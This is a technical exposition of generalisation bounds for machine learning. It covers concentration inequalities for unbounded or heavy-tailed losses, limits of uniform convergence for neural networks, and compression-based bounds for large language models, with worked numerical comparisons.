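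The method is more useful for comparing the trained model ĥ with the best model h* in the class. Take f to be the loss of h minus the loss of h*. If ĥ minimises the training loss, the average of this difference on the sample is at most zero, so the term with K/(K − 1) drops out and K can approach 1. The requirement is now that the mean square of the difference be at most κ times its mean, and this depends on the problem:

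- For squared loss with predictions and targets in [0, 1] and a convex class, κ = 4 works. The square of the difference is at most 4(h − h*)², and convexity ensures that the excess loss is at least E(h − h*)².
- For 0–1 loss, suppose that h* is the best possible filter and that no message has more than a 10% chance of carrying the wrong label. Each disagreement with h* then costs at least 0.8 on average, so κ = 1.25 works.
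- If fair coins decide the labels, no κ works. Two filters that always disagree have the same expected loss, but the difference between their losses is always 1 or −1.

Because the differences range from −1 to 1, the part of the bound that depends on δ is 28.25 ln(1/δ)/n when κ = 1.25. For 100,000 messages this is 0.0008, compared with 0.0077 from applying McDiarmid's inequality to the excess loss. The complexity part depends on r*, which is hard to compute exactly. For 0–1 loss and VC dimension d, it is of order d ln(n/d)/n. Bartlett and colleagues also estimate r* from the sample. Unlike Koltchinskii and Panchenko's earlier iterative method, theirs doesn't require a perfect model. They prove that the estimate is at least r* and, for κ up to 10, at most 3,969 times r*. These bounds explain why learning can be fast, but they are rarely small at ordinary sample sizes.

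### Clipping and its bias

If a loss has no upper limit, the simplest remedy is to clip it, replacing ℓ with min(ℓ, c). The clipped loss has range c, and clipping is 1-Lipschitz, so by the contraction lemma it does not increase the complexity. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model satisfies

R(h) ≤ (clipped training loss) + 2 Rad_n + c√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) + E max(ℓ − c, 0).

The last term is the bias, the part of the expected loss that clipping removes. Someone who cares only about the clipped loss can leave it out. Its size depends on losses above c, and a small sample may not include any. In the earlier example, where one message in 50,000 causes a loss of 10,000 and the rest cause at most 1, clipping at 1 reduces the range by a factor of 10,000 but removes about 0.2 from the expected loss.

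The bias is small when the loss has light tails. For example, a loss with an exponential distribution and mean 1 exceeds c with probability e^(−c), and its bias is also e^(−c). With one model, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the best threshold is 4.4, and the confidence term and bias add up to 0.066. Bernstein's inequality is less sensitive to the range and allows a threshold of 9.2, which reduces the total to 0.026.

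If we know only that the mean square of the loss is at most M_2, clipping the loss at c introduces a bias of at most M_2/(4c), because ℓ − c ≤ ℓ²/(4c) for every ℓ. Choosing c to minimize the sum of this bias and McDiarmid's term gives a bound that falls only as n^(−1/4). With M_2 = 1 and 10,000 examples, the bound is 0.111. Using Bernstein's inequality instead gives a bound that falls as 1/√n and equals 0.035 for the same values.

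For regression with unbounded targets, Bartlett and colleagues mention the common practice of truncating the targets and separately bounding the probability that any target exceeds the threshold. For language models, another option is to smooth the predictions so that no probability is close to zero.

### Differences that are usually small

Another approach keeps the original loss and relaxes the bounded-differences condition. If replacing one example nearly always changes a function of the sample by a small amount, but occasionally by much more, McDiarmid's inequality has to use the largest possible change. Kutin's 2002 extension allows for both sizes of change. *Almost-everywhere algorithmic stability and generalization error* (Kutin and Niyogi, 2002) applies this extension to learning algorithms that are highly sensitive to one example only on exceptional training sets.

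In Kutin's simplified statement, a change is never larger than b and exceeds λ/n only with probability exp(−Kn), for some K > 0. If n is large enough and t is below a certain limit, then

P(|f − E f| ≥ t) ≤ 4 exp(−nt²/(40λ²)).

For differences of λ/n, the exponent is 80 times smaller than in McDiarmid's inequality. With λ = 1, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the margin would be 0.132, compared with 0.0136 from the two-sided form of McDiarmid's inequality. The probability of an exception must also be exponentially small in n, and b must be finite.

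Combes (2015), in *An extension of McDiarmid's inequality*, removes the limit b and most of the loss in the constants. Let Y be a set that contains the sample with probability 1 − q. Suppose that the values of f on any two samples in Y differ by at most the sum of the c_i over the positions where the samples differ. Outside Y, f can behave in any way at all. If m is the mean of f given that the sample lies in Y, then for t ≥ qΣc_i

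P(f − m ≥ t) ≤ q + exp(−2(t − qΣc_i)²/Σc_i²).

The proof replaces f with a function g that has bounded differences everywhere. For a sample S, g(S) is the infimum, over samples S′ in Y, of f(S′) plus the sum of the c_i at the positions where S and S′ differ. Since g equals f on Y, McDiarmid's bound for g also holds for f, except with probability q. The mean of g exceeds m by at most qΣc_i, which causes the shift in the exponent. With c_i = 1/10,000 and a total failure probability of 0.05, the margin is 0.0123 for q = 0.0001, almost the same as McDiarmid's, and 0.023 for q = 0.01.

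The mean m can be very different from the ordinary mean. Combes gives the example of n fair coin tosses in which f is 2^n if every toss gives 0, and 0 otherwise. The ordinary mean is 1, but f is almost always 0. This is a serious problem for a generalisation bound, because symmetrization bounds the ordinary mean of Φ(S). In the example with rare losses of 10,000, a sample of 1,000 messages contains such a loss with probability 2%. Among samples without one, changing a single message changes the gap of a fixed filter by at most 1/1,000. Combes's inequality then limits the deviation from m to 0.062 with 95% confidence. But m is about 0.2, while the ordinary mean of the gap is 0, because the training loss of a sample without rare messages omits their contribution to the expected loss, which is the same kind of bias that clipping introduces.

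### Sub-Gaussian and sub-exponential differences

The size of a change can also be random. Kontorovich (2013), in *Concentration in unbounded metric spaces and algorithmic stability*, measures it with a distance ρ between examples. Draw two examples z and z′ independently and multiply ρ(z, z′) by a random sign. The sub-Gaussian diameter Δ is the smallest sub-Gaussian parameter of the result, and it can be finite even if distances have no upper limit. If each model's loss changes by at most Lρ(z, z′) when z′ replaces z, then with probability at least 1 − δ

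Φ(S) ≤ E Φ(S) + LΔ√(2 ln(1/δ)/n).

If no distance exceeds D, then Δ is at most D, and the margin is at most twice what McDiarmid's inequality gives for a loss range of LD. The factor of two arises for the same reason as in Azuma's inequality, and Kontorovich considers it inherent in the method.

For normal examples on the real line with variance 1, Δ is √2, and the margin is 0.035 when L = 1 and n = 10,000. For d independent normal features, the margin grows with d, because the mean square distance between two examples is 2d, so Δ is at least √(2d). With ten features, the margin is at least 0.109. The standard concentration inequality for Lipschitz functions of normal variables gives a margin of 0.024 for any number of features, so it is the better choice when the data are normal.

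Exponential variables have heavier tails than any sub-Gaussian variable, so Δ is infinite for them. Maurer and Pontil (2021), in *Some Hoeffding- and Bernstein-type Concentration Inequalities*, cover this case. They fix all examples but the k-th and let f_k be the deviation of f from its average over that example. Its size is the sub-exponential norm

‖f_k‖ = sup over p > 1 of (E|f_k|^p)^(1/p)/p,

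which is finite for variables with exponential tails. If V is the largest possible value of Σ‖f_k‖² and M the largest possible value of any ‖f_k‖, then

P(f − E f > t) ≤ exp(−t²/(4e²V + 2eMt)).

The tail resembles that of a normal variable for small t, where the first term in the denominator dominates, and is exponential for large t, where the second term dominates. A variant replaces 4e²V with twice the largest possible sum of (E f_k⁴)^(1/2) but doubles the factor before Mt. For the exponential loss with 10,000 examples, the first version gives a margin of 0.070 and the variant gives 0.044.

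Maurer and Pontil also prove a sub-Gaussian version. It applies to unbounded losses, but its bound can be looser than McDiarmid's when losses are bounded. For a single model whose loss is 0 or 1 with equal probability, its exponent is 16e ≈ 43 times smaller than McDiarmid's, so the margin rises from 0.012 to 0.081.

For a whole class of L-Lipschitz losses, their bound on Φ(S) has the usual complexity term and, for n ≥ ln(1/δ), the confidence term

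16eL‖x‖√(ln(1/δ)/n),

where ‖x‖ stands for the sub-exponential norm of the length of an example. The result applies, for instance, to linear regression with absolute error when neither the inputs nor the targets have an upper limit. If every example has length 1 and L = 1, the term is 0.75 for 10,000 examples. McDiarmid's inequality gives 0.024, since the losses then have a range of at most 2. Maurer and Pontil point out that a direct calculation for Φ(S) would improve their constant. They also note that the norm of a vector with many independent unbounded components can be large, so the bound works best when examples consist of a bounded signal and a little unbounded noise.

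### Non-negative losses with a finite moment

Many losses have no upper limit but cannot be negative. This is enough for a bound with a small confidence term, even if the losses have infinite variance. Eshima, Esposito and Paudice (2026), in *A One-Sided McDiarmid-Type Inequality for Heavy Tails via Reverse KL Tensorization*, assume that for some p with 1 < p ≤ 2, every model satisfies E ℓ(h, z)^p ≤ M_p. For a countable class, with probability at least 1 − δ, every h satisfies

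R(h) ≤ R̂_S(h) + 2 Rad_n + M_p^(1/p) · ((p/(p − 1)) · ln(1/δ)/n)^((p−1)/p).

The training loss is the ordinary average, with no clipping.

The argument is short for one model fixed in advance, a case that Aminian proved in another 2026 paper. For u ≥ 0 and 1 < p ≤ 2, we have e^(−u) ≤ 1 − u + u^p/p. Setting u = λℓ with λ > 0 and averaging gives

E exp(λ(R(h) − ℓ)) ≤ exp(λR(h)) · (1 − λR(h) + λ^p M_p/p) ≤ exp(λ^p M_p/p).

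As in Hoeffding's proof, we multiply the bounds for n independent examples, apply Markov's inequality and choose the best λ. The result is

P(R(h) − R̂_S(h) ≥ t) ≤ exp(−n · ((p − 1)/p) · t^(p/(p−1))/M_p^(1/(p−1))).

For a class of models, Eshima and colleagues ask how far Φ(S) could rise if only the k-th example changed. The rise would be largest if every model had zero loss on the new example. Let h_k be a model that nearly attains the largest gap when the k-th loss is counted as zero. Then Φ(S) can rise by at most only slightly more than ℓ(h_k, z_k)/n. Since the choice of h_k doesn't depend on z_k, the p-th moment of its loss on z_k is at most M_p. The argument therefore only requires bounding the moment of each model's loss separately. A method that uses the largest loss over the class on each example would need a much stronger assumption.

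To combine the n examples, Eshima and colleagues prove an inequality for functions g of the sample with g ≤ 0. Writing E_k for an average over the k-th example alone, they show that

ln E exp(g) − E g ≤ the largest possible value of Σ_k (ln E_k exp(g) − E_k g).

This reduces the problem to one example at a time, and the inequality for e^(−u) bounds each term. The usual entropy method also works, but its exponent is only a quarter as large when p = 1.5.

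#### Why only one direction has exponential tails

A single huge loss can raise the training loss far above the expected loss, but no single example can lower it by much because losses can't be negative. The training loss can fall well below the expected loss only if many examples have smaller losses than usual, which is exponentially unlikely.

Suppose that a model's loss exceeds t with probability t^(−1.5) for t ≥ 1. Its mean is 3 and its variance is infinite. Among a million examples, the chance that at least one loss exceeds a million is about 0.1%, and such a loss adds at least 1 to the training loss. By contrast, the probability that the training loss falls at least 1 below the expected loss is less than 10^(−142), by the bound with p = 1.4.

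An upper limit on the expected loss can fail only if the training loss is too low. Comparing the trained model with the best model h* is harder, because that bound also contains R̂_S(h*) − R(h*), which is large when the training loss of h* is too high. With only a finite mean square M_2, Chebyshev's inequality limits this gap to √(M_2/(nδ)). For M_2 = 1 and n = 10,000, that limit is 0.045 at δ = 0.05 but 10 at δ = 10⁻⁶. The margin for a training loss that is too low is 0.053 at δ = 10⁻⁶.

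Lei and co-authors (2026) prove a bound for deviations in both directions when differences have finite p-th moments, with p between 1 and 2. Eshima and colleagues describe one part of the bound as the probability that a single example causes a large change, so for large deviations t the bound falls only as a power of t. For an average with M_p = 1, p = 1.5 and n = 10,000, the version Eshima and colleagues derive from it reaches 5% at a deviation of about 4.7, while their own one-sided bound reaches 5% at 0.097. Lei and co-authors don't assume that the function has an upper limit, and without some such assumption an exponential bound is impossible.

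A more robust estimate of the expected loss can give exponential bounds in both directions. The median-of-means estimator divides the sample into blocks and takes the median of the block averages, so one huge loss distorts only one block's average. Training would also have to use this estimate, whereas the one-sided bound applies to ordinary training losses.

#### The size of the term

The term becomes much larger as p approaches 1. With M_p = 1 it has these values:

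| p | n = 10,000, δ = 0.05 | n = 10,000, δ = 10⁻⁶ | n = 1,000,000, δ = 0.05 | Increase in n that halves the term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.024 | 0.053 | 0.002 | 4 times |
| 1.5 | 0.097 | 0.161 | 0.021 | 8 times |
| 1.2 | 0.349 | 0.450 | 0.162 | 64 times |

For p = 2 the term is √(2M_2 ln(1/δ)/n). If losses lie in [0, B], then M_2 is at most B², so the term is at most twice McDiarmid's, and it is smaller than McDiarmid's when √M_2 is below B/2. For 0–1 loss, M_2 is the largest expected loss in the class, so the new inequality is better than McDiarmid's if every filter errs less than a quarter of the time. In the first example for Bousquet's inequality, where σ² = 0.01, the new term is 0.0008, compared with 0.0009 for Bousquet's, and computing it doesn't require an estimate of the average gap. Bousquet's inequality is better when losses vary little around a large mean, and it also applies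 to differences between losses, which can be negative.

Several methods apply to one model with the exponential loss, which has variance 1 and M_2 = 2. For n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, they compare as follows:

| Method | Margin, including any bias |
|---|---|
| McDiarmid, no clipping | infinite |
| Maurer and Pontil, sub-exponential norm only | 0.070 |
| Clipping at 4.4, then McDiarmid | 0.066 |
| Maurer and Pontil, with fourth moments | 0.044 |
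| Eshima and colleagues, p = 2 | 0.035 |
| Clipping at 9.2, then Bernstein | 0.026 |
| Normal approximation | 0.016 |

Clipping does well here because we know the tail exactly and can compute the bias. In the example with rare losses of 10,000, M_2 is about 2,000. With ten million messages, the term for p = 2 is 0.035, while McDiarmid's inequality with B = 10,000 gives 3.9. With 10,000 messages the term is 1.1, and a better inequality could not reduce it below about 0.2, because most samples of that size contain none of the rare messages.

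A finite moment does not guarantee that the complexity term is small. For linear scores with weights of norm at most W, however, it falls at the same rate as the confidence term. The root of Σ‖x_i‖² is at most (Σ‖x_i‖^p)^(1/p) for p ≤ 2, so the calculation used earlier for linear filters gives

Rad_n ≤ W(E‖x‖^p)^(1/p)/n^((p−1)/p).

Aminian's bound for classes of models applies only to finite classes. It uses the union bound, which replaces ln(1/δ) with ln(N/δ) for a class of N models and removes the complexity term. With N = 1,000, M_p = 1, p = 1.5 and n = 10,000, the margin is 0.144.

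### Reusing examples with fresh noise

Some training methods combine each example with many random draws. For instance, a score-based generative model learns to create images by removing noise. Training adds Gaussian noise to each example x many times, and the model learns to estimate a direction that leads back towards the data. The squared-error loss has no upper limit, so McDiarmid's inequality does not apply. The pairs of examples and noise are also not independent, because many share the same x.

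In *A Generalized McDiarmid Inequality*, Birrell extends the inequality to this case. There are n training examples x_i and m independent noise draws y_ij for each, and the training loss is the average of g(x_i, y_ij) over all nm pairs. The effect of changing y may depend on x, as it does in these models, where the same change in noise can matter more for an x far from the origin. Birrell's condition for the case of sums over pairs is

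|g(x, y) − g(x, y′)| ≤ h_0(y, y′) + r(x)k(y, y′),

where h_0 has exponential tails, and r and k have sub-Gaussian tails. According to Birrell, earlier extensions, including those of Kontorovich and of Maurer and Pontil, could not handle this kind of dependence on x.

The proof first reveals x_i, with the noise averaged out, and then reveals the noise draws for that example one at a time. Hölder's inequality separates the two contributions, and averaging over m draws divides the contribution of the noise by m. Suppose that the examples alone, with the noise averaged out, contribute a variance proxy A. For small deviations, the margin is then approximately

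√(2(A + 4(α² + β²)/m) ln(1/δ)/n),

where α and β measure the effect of the noise. If A and α² + β² both equal 1, ten draws per example give a margin 18% above the limit for infinitely many draws, and a hundred draws give one 2% above it. More noise draws cannot replace more examples, since A does not depend on m.

For score-based models, Birrell's theorem requires the length of a training example to have sub-Gaussian tails. The model's output must also grow at most linearly with its input and satisfy Lipschitz conditions in both the input and the parameters. The excess loss is then of order 1/√n for a model with a fixed number of parameters. Birrell's earlier theorem, from 2025, required bounded data, which includes images with bounded pixel values but excludes data with normal tails. Birrell acknowledges that not every model used in practice satisfies the growth and Lipschitz conditions,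 though designers can enforce them. When all differences have a known finite limit, McDiarmid's inequality still has the best constants.

### Which inequality to use

The choice of inequality depends mainly on what is known about the losses before training. In the table, L is the Lipschitz constant of the losses as functions of the example. Except where noted, the last column gives the term to add to the average gap or to its bound, 2 Rad_n.

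| What is known | Inequality | Resulting term |
|---|---|---|
| Only the range B | McDiarmid | B√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) |
| Range B, and every model's variance is at most σ², well below B²/4 | Bousquet | √(2(σ² + 2B E Φ(S)) ln(1/δ)/n) + B ln(1/δ)/(3n) |
| Bounded losses, and the mean square of the excess loss is at most κ times its mean | Local Rademacher complexity, for the excess loss of the model with the lowest training loss | Whole bound of order r*/κ + ln(1/δ)/n |
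| Only losses up to c matter, or the bias is known to be small | Clipping at c, then McDiarmid or Bousquet | The term for range c, plus any bias |
| Non-negative losses with E ℓ² ≤ M_2 | Eshima and colleagues, p = 2 | √(2M_2 ln(1/δ)/n) |
| Non-negative losses with E ℓ^p ≤ M_p, 1 < p < 2 | Eshima and colleagues | M_p^(1/p) · ((p/(p − 1)) ln(1/δ)/n)^((p−1)/p) |
| Lipschitz losses, sub-Gaussian distances between examples | Kontorovich | LΔ√(2 ln(1/δ)/n) |
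| Lipschitz losses, examples whose lengths have exponential tails | Maurer and Pontil | 16eL‖x‖√(ln(1/δ)/n) |
| Differences of at most c_i, except on samples of total probability q < δ | Combes | qΣc_i + √(Σc_i² ln(1/(δ − q))/2), added to the conditional mean |
| Unbounded losses, each example reused with m noise draws | Birrell | Order √(ln(1/δ)/n), with the noise contribution to the variance proxy divided by m |
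| Finite p-th moments only, 1 < p < 2, and both directions matter | Lei and co-authors | Grows as a power of 1/δ |

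## Judging the bound for neural networks and language models

For an image classifier with 0–1 loss and 50,000 training examples, the confidence term at δ = 0.05 is 0.0055. A neural network passes its input through layers of weighted sums and simple nonlinear functions, but its confidence term is the same as a threshold filter's. If the bound is vacuous for a network, the complexity term must therefore be the cause.

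### Networks that fit random labels

For binary labels, the complexity term is 1 minus twice the best model's average error on random labels. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) carried out a similar test on real networks in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They took CIFAR10, which has 50,000 small colour training images in ten classes, and replaced every label with a random class. They then trained standard networks with the same settings as for the true labels. The networks below were trained without weight decay, which penalises large weights, or altered copies of the images. On the true labels, they all reached a training error of 0.

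| Network | Parameters | Test error, true labels | Training error, random labels | Test error, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 14.3% | 0% | 90.2% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 23.9% | 0.2% | 90.1% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | 47.6% | 0% | 89.5% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1,209,866 | 49.5% | 0.7% | 89.4% |

On ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.2% of the random labels. With weight decay and dropout, which switches off random units during training, it still fitted 91.2%.

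Zhang and colleagues also randomised only some of the CIFAR10 labels, and the networks fitted these labels perfectly at every noise level. Suppose we replace each label, with probability 5/9, by a class drawn uniformly from all ten. Each label is then wrong with probability 1/2. A network that fits the new labels has a 0–1 loss, measured against the true labels, of 1 on the mislabelled images, a random half of the total, and 0 on the rest. Rad_S is therefore near its maximum of 1/2, as it is for the lookup tables, and the bound is vacuous.

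Any bound on the gap between expected and training loss that depends only on the class of networks, the images and the sample size must also hold for random labels. Inception's gap on random labels is 0.90, so even a sharper proof could not bring the bound below 0.90. Such a bound therefore cannot guarantee Inception's error of 14% on the true labels.

Zhang and colleagues prove that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can memorise any n distinct inputs with d features, whatever their target values. The network first projects the inputs to n distinct points on a line. Each of its n hidden units outputs 0 up to a threshold and rises linearly after it, and the thresholds alternate with the points. The output weights that fit the targets then solve a triangular system of linear equations, which has a solution for any target values. For CIFAR10, cropped to 28 × 28 pixels in three colours,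 this takes 102,352 weights, about 6% of the small Inception network's total.

One possible explanation is that training only ever reaches a small, simple part of the class. The 2026 paper *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* points out that the training error on random labels would then be high. But training could still reach a simpler set of networks on true labels than on random ones, and a bound might use this.

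### Norm-based bounds that grow with the sample

Norm-based bounds are meant to describe that smaller set by the size of the weights, as 2WX/(γ√n) does for linear filters. For networks, the product of the layers' spectral norms typically replaces W. A layer's spectral norm is the largest factor by which its weights can stretch a vector. Many of these bounds also depend on the distance between the final weights and their random starting values.

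In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) measured how these quantities change with the sample size n. They trained five-layer networks with 1,024 units per layer on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, until 99% of the training images had a margin of at least 10. The distance from the starting weights grew at least as fast as n^0.4, and the product of spectral norms grew in proportion to n. The test error fell as n^(−0.43), but two well-known bounds rose at least as fast as n^0.68. At these rates, training on 16 times as many images would cut the test error to 30% of its former value and make the bounds more than six times as large.

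These networks updated their weights after every image. The bounds behaved better with larger batches, so they do not always grow. When they do grow, they would not explain why more data help, even with smaller constants.

### A supremum over trained models only

Weight norms may describe trained networks poorly. Nagarajan and Kolter therefore considered the smallest class that a uniform bound could use. They choose a collection of samples with total probability at least 1 − δ and let H contain only the models that training returns on those samples. The bound must then be at least the largest absolute gap |R(h) − R̂_S(h)| over all h in H and all S in the collection. Even for the collection that makes this largest gap smallest, it can be close to 1 when every trained model is almost perfect.

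Their simplest example is a linear classifier. The label y is 1 or −1 with equal probability. Each input has a few signal features, equal to 2yu for a fixed vector u of length 1/√n, and d noise features, which are independent and normal with mean 0 and variance 32/d. Training takes one gradient step from zero weights. The signal weights become 2nu, and the noise weights become the sum of the training examples' noise vectors, each multiplied by its label.

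Let n = 10,000 and d = 1,024n, or about ten million. On a new example, the signal contributes 4 to the margin yh(x) and the noise contributes a random amount with standard deviation 1, so the classifier errs with probability 0.00003. The weights contain a copy of each training example's noise vector. On a training example, this copy adds the vector's squared length, about 32, to the margin, raising it to about 36. If we reverse the sign of every noise feature in the training sample, the margins become about 4 − 32 = −28, and the classifier gets every reversed example wrong.

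Because the noise is symmetric, the reversed sample has the same distribution as the original. If a collection of samples has probability 0.95, a random sample and its reversal both belong to it with probability at least 0.90. Any such collection therefore contains some samples along with their reversals. For almost any such pair, the model trained on the original has an expected loss near 0 and an average loss of 1 on the reversal, so the largest absolute gap between the two losses is close to 1.

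A similar construction shows that the Rademacher complexity term for the class of trained models is close to 1. If we draw random signs σ_i, reverse the noise only in the examples with σ_i = 1, and train on the result, the trained model misclassifies the original versions of exactly those examples. The class can therefore match almost any pattern of signs. The norm-based term 2WX/(γ√n) is even larger, about 1.9 for every n, because here W is 6√n, X is about 5.7 and γ is 36.

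The signed gap Φ(S), however, is nearly zero for this class, because no typical trained model has an expected loss much above 0.00003. Symmetrization makes the bound loose here, as it did for lookup tables when all mail was ordinary. Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge that their theorem does not cover one-sided bounds, but reply that the existing techniques are in effect two-sided. These include PAC-Bayes bounds, which apply to a model drawn at random from a distribution that may depend on the data. In this example we know Φ(S) is small only because we already know the trained models are accurate, which is what a generalisation bound is supposed to establish.

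They found the same effect experimentally in a trained neural network, but did not prove it. The two classes were spheres of radius 1 and 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions, and the network had 100,000 hidden units. Its test error fell roughly as 1/√n as the training sample size n grew from about 4,000 to 65,000. They then moved every training point to the other sphere and switched its label. This gives another sample with the same distribution, and the network misclassified every point in it.

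These results don't rule out uniform bounds in other settings. Nagarajan's thesis, *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021), notes that such bounds might still work when training uses explicit regularisation such as weight decay. The results also don't contradict the classical theorem that a classification problem is learnable only if uniform convergence holds. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) explains that uniform convergence may be necessary for learnability without explaining why one algorithm succeeds on one distribution.

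### A class that depends on the sample

Nagarajan and Kolter's class must be the same for every sample in the collection, so it contains models trained on reversed data. Sachs, van Erven and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Guarantees via Algorithm-dependent Rademacher Complexity*, let the class vary with the data. They draw two independent samples and form 2^n mixtures by taking the i-th example, for each i, from one sample or the other. The class consists of the models that training returns on these mixtures. The average gap of the trained model is at most twice the Rademacher complexity of this class on one of the samples, averaged over draws of both. The symmetrization proof still works because swapping the i-th examples of the two samples only turns one mixture into another.

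In the linear example, this average version avoids the failure because two independent samples almost never contain both an example and its reversal. As the number of noise features per example grows, the largest fraction of a sample that any of the 2^n models misclassifies tends to zero, and so does the complexity.

The version that holds with high probability does not avoid it. For a loss range B, it bounds the gap by

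4·(largest possible complexity) + B√(8 ln(2/δ)/n),

where the first term covers essentially every pair of samples, however unlikely. Some pairs are almost exact reversals of each other, so the largest complexity is about 1/2 again. The confidence term is also more than four times as large as in the basic theorem. Sachs and colleagues cannot use McDiarmid's inequality to get from the average to high probability, because replacing one example may change the trained model completely. Their applications include stochastic gradient descent on strongly convex losses, a much easier case than deep networks.

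### Description length instead of Rademacher complexity

Computed bounds for language models usually replace Rademacher complexity with description length. Fix a code before seeing the data that gives each model a string of bits, such that no string is the beginning of another. By Kraft's inequality, the numbers 2^(−k), where k is the length of a model's string, add up to at most 1. We can therefore give each model a failure probability of 2^(−k)δ and apply Hoeffding's inequality to it. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model satisfies

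R(h) ≤ R̂_S(h) + B√((k ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/(2n)).

This is the finite-class bound with δ divided unequally among the models. A model with a short description gets a small margin even if the class contains networks that memorise everything.

The guarantee applies to the compressed model. In the linear example, deleting the noise weights leaves a classifier with a short description and a useful bound. Nagarajan and Kolter show that no uniform bound can extend this guarantee to the original classifier, even though the two classifiers agree on nearly all new examples.

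### Log loss and smoothed predictions

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word) given the preceding text. Its usual loss is the log loss −ln p, where p is the probability of the token that actually follows. This loss is measured in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits, the unit for base-2 logarithms. Since p can be arbitrarily close to 0, the loss has no upper limit.

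Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, mix the model's prediction with a uniform one. For a vocabulary of V tokens and a weight α between 0 and 1, the new probability is (1 − α)p + α/V. It lies between α/V and 1 − α + α/V, so the loss range is

B = ln(1 + (1 − α)V/α).

For V = 50,000 and α = 0.1, B is 13.0 nats. Reducing α to 0.01 raises B only to 15.4. Smoothing with α = 0.1 increases the loss on any token by at most 0.11 nats. Unlike clipping, smoothing leaves no bias term to estimate, because it changes the model instead of the loss, but the bound then applies only to the smoothed model.

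Even when the loss has a finite range, the Rademacher complexity term can be too large to be useful. *COMPOTE* (Castres Saint Martin, Calauzènes and colleagues, 2026) proves a Rademacher bound for a system that recommends the next product to a customer. It assumes that every product's probability is at least ε, so the loss has a range of ln(1/ε). The catalogues contain about 25,000 products, so ε cannot exceed 1/25,000. With the largest possible ε, 50,000 customers and δ = 0.05, the confidence term is about 0.06 nats. But the loss is −ln p, where p is the probability of the correct product, and its slope can be as large as 1/ε. The bound therefore multiplies the complexity of the probabilities by 2/ε, which is at least 50,000. With this factor, a class of only two models whose probabilities for the correct product always differ by 0.01 has a complexity term of 0.9 nats.

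### Documents or tokens

The tokens in a document depend on each other, so they cannot serve as the independent examples z_i. In their 2023 paper, Lotfi and colleagues instead use whole documents as examples and define a document's loss as its average log loss per token. This bounds the expected loss on new documents, but there are far fewer documents than tokens. With ten million documents and B = 13.0, the margin stays below 1 nat only if the model's description is at most about 170,000 bits, or 21 kilobytes. GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, has 124 million parameters, and even one bit for each would give a margin of 27 nats.

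They therefore trained networks that were compressible from the start. The weights equal a random starting point plus a change that depends on a short vector, and the code stores only this vector in rounded form. For the GPT-2 small design, the bound is 12.12 bits per token, compared with 15.62 for uniform guessing. They call a bound vacuous if it is no better than uniform guessing, a stricter test than comparing it with the largest possible loss. The compressed model performs poorly, with a validation loss of 10.53 bits and often ungrammatical output. An ordinary model of the same size has a validation loss of 4.35 bits but a bound of 70.76.

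Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, use a martingale to count tokens instead of documents. For a fixed model, the loss on each token minus its expected value given the preceding text is a martingale increment, so Azuma's inequality applies. For m tokens, the margin is

B√((k ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/(2m)).

The constant is the sharp one because, given the preceding text, each loss lies in an interval of length B. In their version, the smoothing weight can vary from token to token, in which case B is the root mean square of the interval lengths.

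This bounds a different quantity, the average loss if someone kept every context in the training text and drew a new next token for each. It doesn't cover new contexts. In the extreme case where the context always determines the next token, the new tokens are the same as the old ones, so a lookup table of the training text would have a low loss by this measure and could still be useless on any other document.

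Lotfi and colleagues used the language model LLaMA2-7B to approximate the distribution of next tokens in real text, and found that many contexts allow a wide range of continuations. For GPT-2 models with 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters, their estimate of the bounded quantity had a correlation of 97.9% with accuracy on other tasks. This suggests that the quantity ranks models within one family sensibly, but the correlation doesn't make the bound a guarantee for new documents.

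With tokens as the sample unit, ordinary models compressed only by rounding their weights have non-vacuous bounds:

| Source | Model | Sample unit | Bound, bits per token | Uniform guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lotfi and colleagues, 2023 | GPT-2 design, 124 million parameters | Document | 12.12 | 15.62 |
| Lotfi and colleagues, 2023 | GPT-2 design, 849 million | Document | 12.01 | 15.62 |
| Lotfi and colleagues, 2024 | GPT-2, 124 million | Token | 7.61 | 15.62 |
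| Lotfi and colleagues, 2024 | GPT-2, 774 million | Token | 10.47 | 15.62 |
| Lotfi and colleagues, 2024 | LLaMA2, 7 billion | Token | 4.28 | 14.97 |
| Lotfi and colleagues, 2024 | LLaMA2, 70 billion | Token | 6.39 | 14.97 |

The GPT-2 bounds use a collection of web pages with 9 billion tokens, and the LLaMA2 bounds use one with 1.2 trillion. For comparison with the GPT-2 bound of 7.61 bits, the 2024 paper also computes bounds for Markov chains, which predict each token from a fixed number of preceding ones. The best of these is 10.5 bits, from a chain that uses only the previous token. The GPT-2 bound is lower, so it reflects more than the statistics of neighbouring words.

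The larger LLaMA2 model has the worse bound because its description is longer. At two bits per parameter and a loss range of 18 bits, the margin is about 1.2 bits for 7 billion parameters and 3.6 bits for 70 billion. The larger model has a lower training loss, but the reduction is smaller than the increase in the margin.

### Larger models and shorter descriptions

Developers usually train larger models on more text. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, consider models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, roughly the ratio that gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of computation. They replace Azuma's inequality with one that uses the variation of the losses. Let C be the description length in nats divided by the number of tokens, apart from a negligible term that contains δ. The margin is then

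C ln V + Σ√C + √(2C) + (loss from rounding the weights),

where Σ measures how far the losses stray from what the model itself expects, and √(2C) is the cost of smoothing.

In the worked example, each parameter takes three bits, so C is about 1/9. The four terms add up to about 1.8 nats. The model's training loss is about 2 nats, and uniform guessing has a loss of about 11 nats. With α = 0.1, the margin from Azuma's inequality alone would be 3.1 nats.

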